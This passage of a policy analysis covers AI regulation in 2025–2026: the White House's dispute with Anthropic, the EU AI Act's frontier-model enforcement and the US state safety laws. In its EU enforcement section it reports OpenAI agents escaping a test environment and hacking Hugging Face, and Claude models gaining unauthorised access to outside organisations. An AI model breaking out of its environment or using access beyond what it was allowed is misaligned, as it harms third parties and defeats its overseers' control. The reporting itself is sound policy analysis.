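The administration's most direct dispute about catastrophic risk came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as fear-mongering. The essay called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears.

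*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the disagreement between Sacks and Clark. Sacks thought predictions that AI would destroy humanity and replace most workers had been wrong. In his view, models were improving gradually and several companies were competing, which was good for innovation. Clark thought this judgement was premature because more capable models might learn to improve themselves, and progress could then speed up. "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand," he wrote.

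Sacks's evidence was a good argument against anyone who had predicted disaster by 2025. It was much weaker against Clark, who was worried about future systems. One would expect several years of gradual improvement if Sacks was right, but also if Clark was right and the faster period had not begun.

The evidence about biological weapons was more immediate. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic reported worrying improvements in relevant capabilities and said it had activated stronger protections when it launched Claude Opus 4. It described this as a precaution, so the step did not show that the model could help someone build a weapon. The White House evidently took the possibility seriously enough to have CAISI test for it.

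By 2025, the two sides agreed that some severe risks deserved government attention. They disagreed about risks that nobody had yet observed, and about whether developers should have legal duties before someone observed them. Lutnick's standard of "demonstrable" risk was hard to apply because someone has to test a model to demonstrate that it is dangerous, and CAISI could test only the models that developers chose to share.

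### Regulatory capture

Vance made a different argument in Paris, about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He said those demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market", a passage that a supporter quotes in From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*. A large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot, so a costly rule may protect it from competition. Vance's example was the GDPR, which he said had left small firms with endless compliance costs and led some to block European users.

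In a post on 14 October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

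Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and that start-ups were among its most important customers. He somewhat overstated the exemption, because smaller developers above the law's compute threshold still have to report critical incidents. But most start-ups train no models near that threshold, and the heavier duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

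Amodei's reply is convincing about who bears the cost of SB 53, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's motives are. Albergotti judged the company's concern to be sincere, but also quoted a more critical view from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company still benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could work on. Anthropic could be sincere and still profit from SB 53, and the law could still be good policy.

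Industry capture is a poor general explanation of who wanted regulation. The tech industry had lobbied hard against SB 1047, with OpenAI among the opponents, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules in Europe. Brundage agreed that capture was a reasonable concern, but replied to Vance that the warnings did not come only from Big Tech. He cited a new international scientific report that seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that some company leaders continued to raise the alarm under Trump, even though they had little to gain from it.

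### The race with China

Trump opened *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If the country that builds the best AI gains a lasting economic and military advantage, a rule that slows American developers could threaten national security.

The administration offered more evidence that the AI race mattered than that safety rules would make the United States lose it. In Paris, Vance credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment. He said the world would spend $700 billion on AI in 2028 and expected more than half of it to go to the United States. The Action Plan compared American electricity capacity, which had stagnated since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing grid. That comparison is an argument for faster permits and more power stations. Neither the speech nor the plan included an estimate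 of how much time or money a frontier developer would need for a reporting duty or a safety test.

Amodei agreed that the US should stay ahead of China, but argued that a single state law covering the largest companies threatened that lead far less than selling China advanced chips it could not make itself. In July, Anthropic had criticised the administration for reversing its position and allowing exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Anthropic said that Huawei's chips had more raw computing power, but that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much work a trained model can do when it answers questions. The administration's own Action Plan had called denying adversaries advanced computing a matter of national security. Allowing the sales therefore weakened its claim to be putting the race first, though it did not prove that safety rules would do little to slow US companies.

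### Censorship and ideology

Lutnick made the broadest version of the last claim when he announced CAISI. He said, without giving an example, that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" for far too long.

Vance cited AI image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and he blamed an ideological agenda. These were real failures, but they came from how companies had designed their products, and no safety regulation had required them. The Trump administration had some basis for connecting AI policy with its opponents' social aims, because Biden's executive order contained a section on equity and civil rights. But the order's reporting requirement for frontier models concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the administration could have kept it while dropping the rest.

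The Action Plan also confused these subjects. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

In response to the related charge that Anthropic's own models were politically biased, Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than those of most other large providers. He added that no model was balanced in every reply and that a critic could always pick outputs that made one look slanted. His evidence was about model outputs and did not show whether earlier safety policy had restricted speech.

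The administration was meanwhile willing to set its own conditions for what models produced. Under the Action Plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect on the same day. The condition was weaker than a general law because developers could avoid it by giving up federal contracts, but officials would still have to decide which answers were objective.

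### Dissent among Republicans

Not all Republicans in Congress shared the White House's view. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. At least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted to remove it. The vote is stronger evidence that they opposed a ban on regulation than that they supported regulation, because a senator could have voted this way to defend states' rights without wanting rules for frontier models.

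Some Republicans wanted the federal government to restrict AI companies. Amodei named Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies against selling advanced chips to China, a position that requires binding limits on American exporters. Albergotti noted that lawmakers across the political spectrum were examining chatbot safety, particularly for children, and that some were interested in federal action.

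Hawley went furthest on frontier models. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them.

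## 2025 and 2026: the EU puts its frontier-model rules into force

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, ten days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems.

### How a model enters the strictest category

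The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for what Article 51 calls high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Under Article 52, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the developer does not notify it, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, developers are expected to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate computing power well in advance.

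Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the efficiency the Commission assumes, the run would cross the threshold after about 23 days. But the developer knows from its plan that the run will cross it, so the two weeks could begin before training does.

A developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It must base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

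Article 51 requires the European Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but the figure had not changed by July 2026.

### Four duties and a code of practice

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, gives developers of systemic-risk models four extra duties in fairly general language. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure in the chapter, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the security measures.

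| Duty in Article 55 | Procedure in the code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests | Test for each systemic risk, and bring in qualified outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model | Write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model |
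| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Restrict who can reach the model, require multi-factor authentication and guard against insiders |

A developer that follows the code starts with the framework, which describes the capabilities that would put a model at each level of risk for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer then tests the model, compares the results with those levels and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has promised to reduce the risk before going ahead.

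The developer sets its own standards, as under California's SB 53, and could make them permissive. But in the EU, the AI Office receives the framework and the model report, and it can run its own tests on the model if it doubts them.

While 13 independent experts were drafting the code, its critics argued over which risks developers would have to consider. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, that risks to fundamental rights and democracy belonged at the core of the assessment. When enforcement began, the Commission's description of developers' duties included threats to fundamental rights.

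Virkkunen later told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 itself requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must carry them out. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code, so a developer that has not signed the code could contest that requirement.

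A developer notifies the Commission, assesses the risks, files its report and releases the model without waiting for approval, so the rules are not a licensing system. It is up to the AI Office to intervene if it disagrees with the assessment.

### Who signed the code

Signing the code is voluntary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted the whole code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, do not appear on the European Commission's list.

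Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. xAI's decision to accept the chapter on catastrophic risk but reject those on transparency and copyright is a clue to what the industry disliked.

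Companies that refuse to sign the code must show by other means that they comply with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They also lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

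### What the Commission can do

Models released since August 2025 have had to comply from the start, while developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission would normally ask for information first, evaluate the model if the answers left it in doubt, and require safeguards or a recall only if it then found a serious risk. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

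To evaluate a model, the European Commission may request access to its weights, source code and hosting systems, as well as any access that the developer's own staff have, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can also require the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and adjust its model to them.

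The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work after reviewing their financial and contractual ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and secure. These conditions matter to developers because a poorly protected copy of a model's weights would be a target for theft.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach.

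In April, while the Commission was drafting these procedures, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called for better rights of defence and more attention to the security of models. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text gives them at least 21 days.

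The AI Office had few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has tried to fill part of the gap with the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

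### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that looks too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th.

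According to Mondaq, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of its informal talks on compliance. Those letters had more to do with copyright than with catastrophic risk, so the number of companies questioned overstates how much frontier-safety enforcement was under way.

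Virkkunen said the AI Office had not questioned every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests are preliminary and can lead to a formal investigation, but they are not accusations of a breach.

Events over the summer had made the questions about security more pressing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude a real internet connection.

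On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the AI Act was "fully enforced". That was true of the duties for general-purpose models, but the rules on high-risk uses had not started to apply.

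OpenAI and Anthropic at first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the summary in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. Virkkunen told its members that the security questions included whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

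On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that both companies had filed incident reports as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline cannot fix that problem, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident.

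The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not fined any company under the frontier-model rules or removed any model from the market.

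### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents will probably depend on whether this exemption applies. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that it does, because the incidents happened during tests, and that the Commission therefore has no power over them.

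The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which covers risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would achieve little if developers had no duties until they released a model. Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The breach would then be the inadequate assessment, regardless of what the agents did afterwards.

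The exemption should also matter less for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped a test, because the text refers to activity before a model reaches the market. Part of the case may therefore depend on which models were involved. No court has ruled on any of this. If the exemption does cover internal testing, the EU's main frontier-safety law would barely apply to accidents before release, the kind that prompted its first investigation.

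### Pressure from Washington and from European business

The American government openly objected to these rules. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission confirmed the code of practice in August 2025, the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that looser digital rules could help them get a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs.

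Most of those threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition. Trade threats aimed specifically at Article 55 are harder to find.

European companies also wanted relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties began on schedule in August. Mistral signed the code even though it had asked for the pause.

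Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, supplied much of the economic argument. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, he said heavy and overlapping regulation was holding back the EU's technology companies. In a speech in September 2025, he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood. He did not call for a pause in the rules on frontier models, and said the code of practice had helped clarify companies' responsibilities.

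### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. The package came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement of the frontier-model rules began.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
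| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose and systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus rolled back nothing that was already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Breaking them can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum penalty for breaching the frontier-model duties.

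The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to practical preparations. Companies with high-risk systems need technical standards to follow and bodies to check their compliance, and neither was ready. Before the Omnibus passed, Lawfare noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

This makes it hard to attribute the delay to American pressure. The American administration had complained about the code for frontier models, but the EU kept it. The EU delayed the rules on high-risk uses, which Draghi and European companies had asked it to postpone and for which the standards were late. American threats may have made Brussels more willing to simplify its laws in general, but the European requests and the late standards are enough to explain this delay.

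Europe's dependence on American models gives Washington another kind of influence. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The following month the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, connected this to the Commission's reliance on negotiated access to American systems. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe but cannot require it to offer one there.

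The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would test American influence more directly than the Omnibus did, because they would apply the frontier-model rules to two leading American developers. Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could worsen the dispute. Bloomberg's sources gave no reason for the possible delay to January.

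## 2025 and 2026: US states legislate and the White House tries to stop them

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois had. The Trump administration tried to stop state laws of this kind with lawsuits, conditions on federal money and direct pressure on legislators. It helped stop a bill in Utah and went to court against a law in Colorado, which the state rewrote before any judge had decided whether it was constitutional.

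### Three laws on one template

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office called it the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In findings that AGORA reproduces, California's legislators said that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. For that reason, they no longer relied on voluntary commitments.

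New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the original bill had set, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

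Hochul had signed the original bill eight days after Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, so federal pressure may have encouraged her to soften it. But she said her objection was to the drafting, and copying California's definitions also meant that developers did not have to follow a second set.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Eleven Republicans were among the bill's sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Polk (2026) compares New York's amended act with California's, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains what Illinois added.

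| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for developers active in New York | Same thresholds |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the state's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a share of the state's costs and a yearly independent audit |
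| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

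Only large developers face these penalties. For the smallest, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or pay its share of the costs. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the statements and can write detailed rules under the act, a power that California did not give its own agency.

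The three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The danger must be foreseeable and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or about $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

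These laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer whose agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, might therefore not have to report the break-in.

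However, the American laws are clearer than the EU's about internal use of models. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing, whereas SB 53 explicitly requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

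A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the general deadline in all three states. Each state also has a way for developers to satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equally strict federal standard, although Davis Polk notes that none exists yet. California's legislators accepted the case for a single rulebook within the state, since SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

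Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer would find it hard to avoid all three.

### What the Illinois audit checks

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on developers to describe their own safety work accurately. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties on frameworks, reports and risk assessments.

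Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

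If a developer's framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release, an auditor could ask for the test records to check whether the company had skipped one. Without an audit, the Attorney General might learn of a skipped test only from an employee or from a gap in the published report. But the developer could pass its audit with a risky model if the framework didn't require the test, or set a very high bar for what counted as dangerous.

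The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said legislators in his state were considering how to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted lawmakers first to define what an AI audit would measure. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the standards for financial audits would not cover how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

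### Trump's order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. He complained that fifty different state regimes were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some were regulating business beyond their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until it did, federal agencies were to act against the state laws he considered most onerous.

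| Agency | What Trump ordered it to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state laws, including any to refer to the task force | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 90 days |
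| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list |

The broadband money came from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for high-speed internet connections. Trump's condition applied to "non-deployment" funds, the part available for purposes other than building networks. A state could keep its AI law if it gave up that money. He also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Under those conditions, a state that already had an offending law might have to agree not to enforce it while it received the grant.

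Two of these instructions could affect the frontier laws. One required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. These could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure duties. The other concerned a federal disclosure standard, which could displace both laws if the Federal Communications Commission had the legal power to adopt it.

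Trump told his advisers not to ask Congress to override state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. Those exceptions covered only the proposal to Congress, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). At least 38 states had AI laws by then, though most of these laws had little to do with frontier models. The previous year's bills had mainly addressed issues like deepfakes and whether people knew they were talking to a chatbot, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

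### Whether the administration can act without Congress

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called the order an "illegal power grab" and introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from spending money on it.

Their argument is about who made the federal law that is supposed to override state law. Congress expressly barred states from regulating airline fares, routes and services when it deregulated the airlines, and it also limited what states could do about emissions from new cars. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts those statutes with the task force, which has no comparable act of Congress to enforce. The government still had to choose a state law, find a legal ground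 for challenging it and persuade a court.

The administration answers that it would be enforcing existing limits on the states. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, described the task force's targets as "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful" state laws. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the order as giving the federal government tools to "push back against the most onerous and excessive state regulation". On this account, the president's lawyers ask judges to strike down laws that states had no right to pass, rather than the president cancelling them himself.

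That is a sound defence of the power to sue, but the order went further. It told the task force to challenge state laws "inconsistent with the policy" of minimal regulation, even though a state law can conflict with a president's policy and still be lawful.

Trump also gave a practical reason for the order when he signed it, saying that if companies needed separate approval from every state, "you could forget it", Broadband Breakfast reported. None of the three frontier laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. New York comes closest, by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state.

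The FTC's theory goes further than a constitutional lawsuit because it depends on reading an existing federal statute, the ban on deceptive business practices, as overriding state AI laws. Suppose a state requires a developer to change a truthful output so that different groups receive similar results. If the changed output is misleading, the developer would break federal law by obeying the state, and such a conflict is one of the grounds for implied preemption.

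On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. The draft treated a law such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied on 31 July that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

EPIC's objection is strong because a policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute, and a court would still have to decide whether Congress meant to displace state law. The theory also requires a state law that makes a model's output deceptive, and even the executive order claimed only that Colorado's law "may" force models to produce false results. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate safety procedures and disclosure, so the theory would give the FTC little to use against them.

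### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The White House had more immediate success with a letter. In early 2026 Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in technology sales at Google, was sponsoring HB 286, a bill similar to California's law. The bill set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue.

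Fiefia's bill would also have required a large developer to publish a plan to protect children if its chatbot had a million monthly users and could foreseeably attract minors.

A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate and credits the administration with helping to stop it. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts may be right, since sponsors sometimes withdraw bills that have no chance of passing.

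The letter had no legal force, but Utah's Republican majority had more political reason to heed a Republican president than Democrats in New York or Illinois did. By calling the bill unfixable, the White House also ruled out the kind of bargain that Hochul had struck over the RAISE Act. Trump had told his advisers to leave child safety to the states, but the child-protection plan did not save the bill.

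Fiefia then ran for the state Senate. On 23 June he beat sitting senator Dan McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and by November he was senator-elect. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily. It is weaker evidence that voters wanted a frontier law, because they may have chosen him for other reasons.

He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. At the December panel he said states should keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, the federal government would eventually regulate much of what his own bill covers. He argues that Utah should act now because Congress has not.

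### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covered AI systems of any size, not just frontier models, if they played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treated or affected groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or age. Businesses that used these systems had to assess the systems' impact every year. Supporters argued that biased software was already affecting who got jobs and homes.

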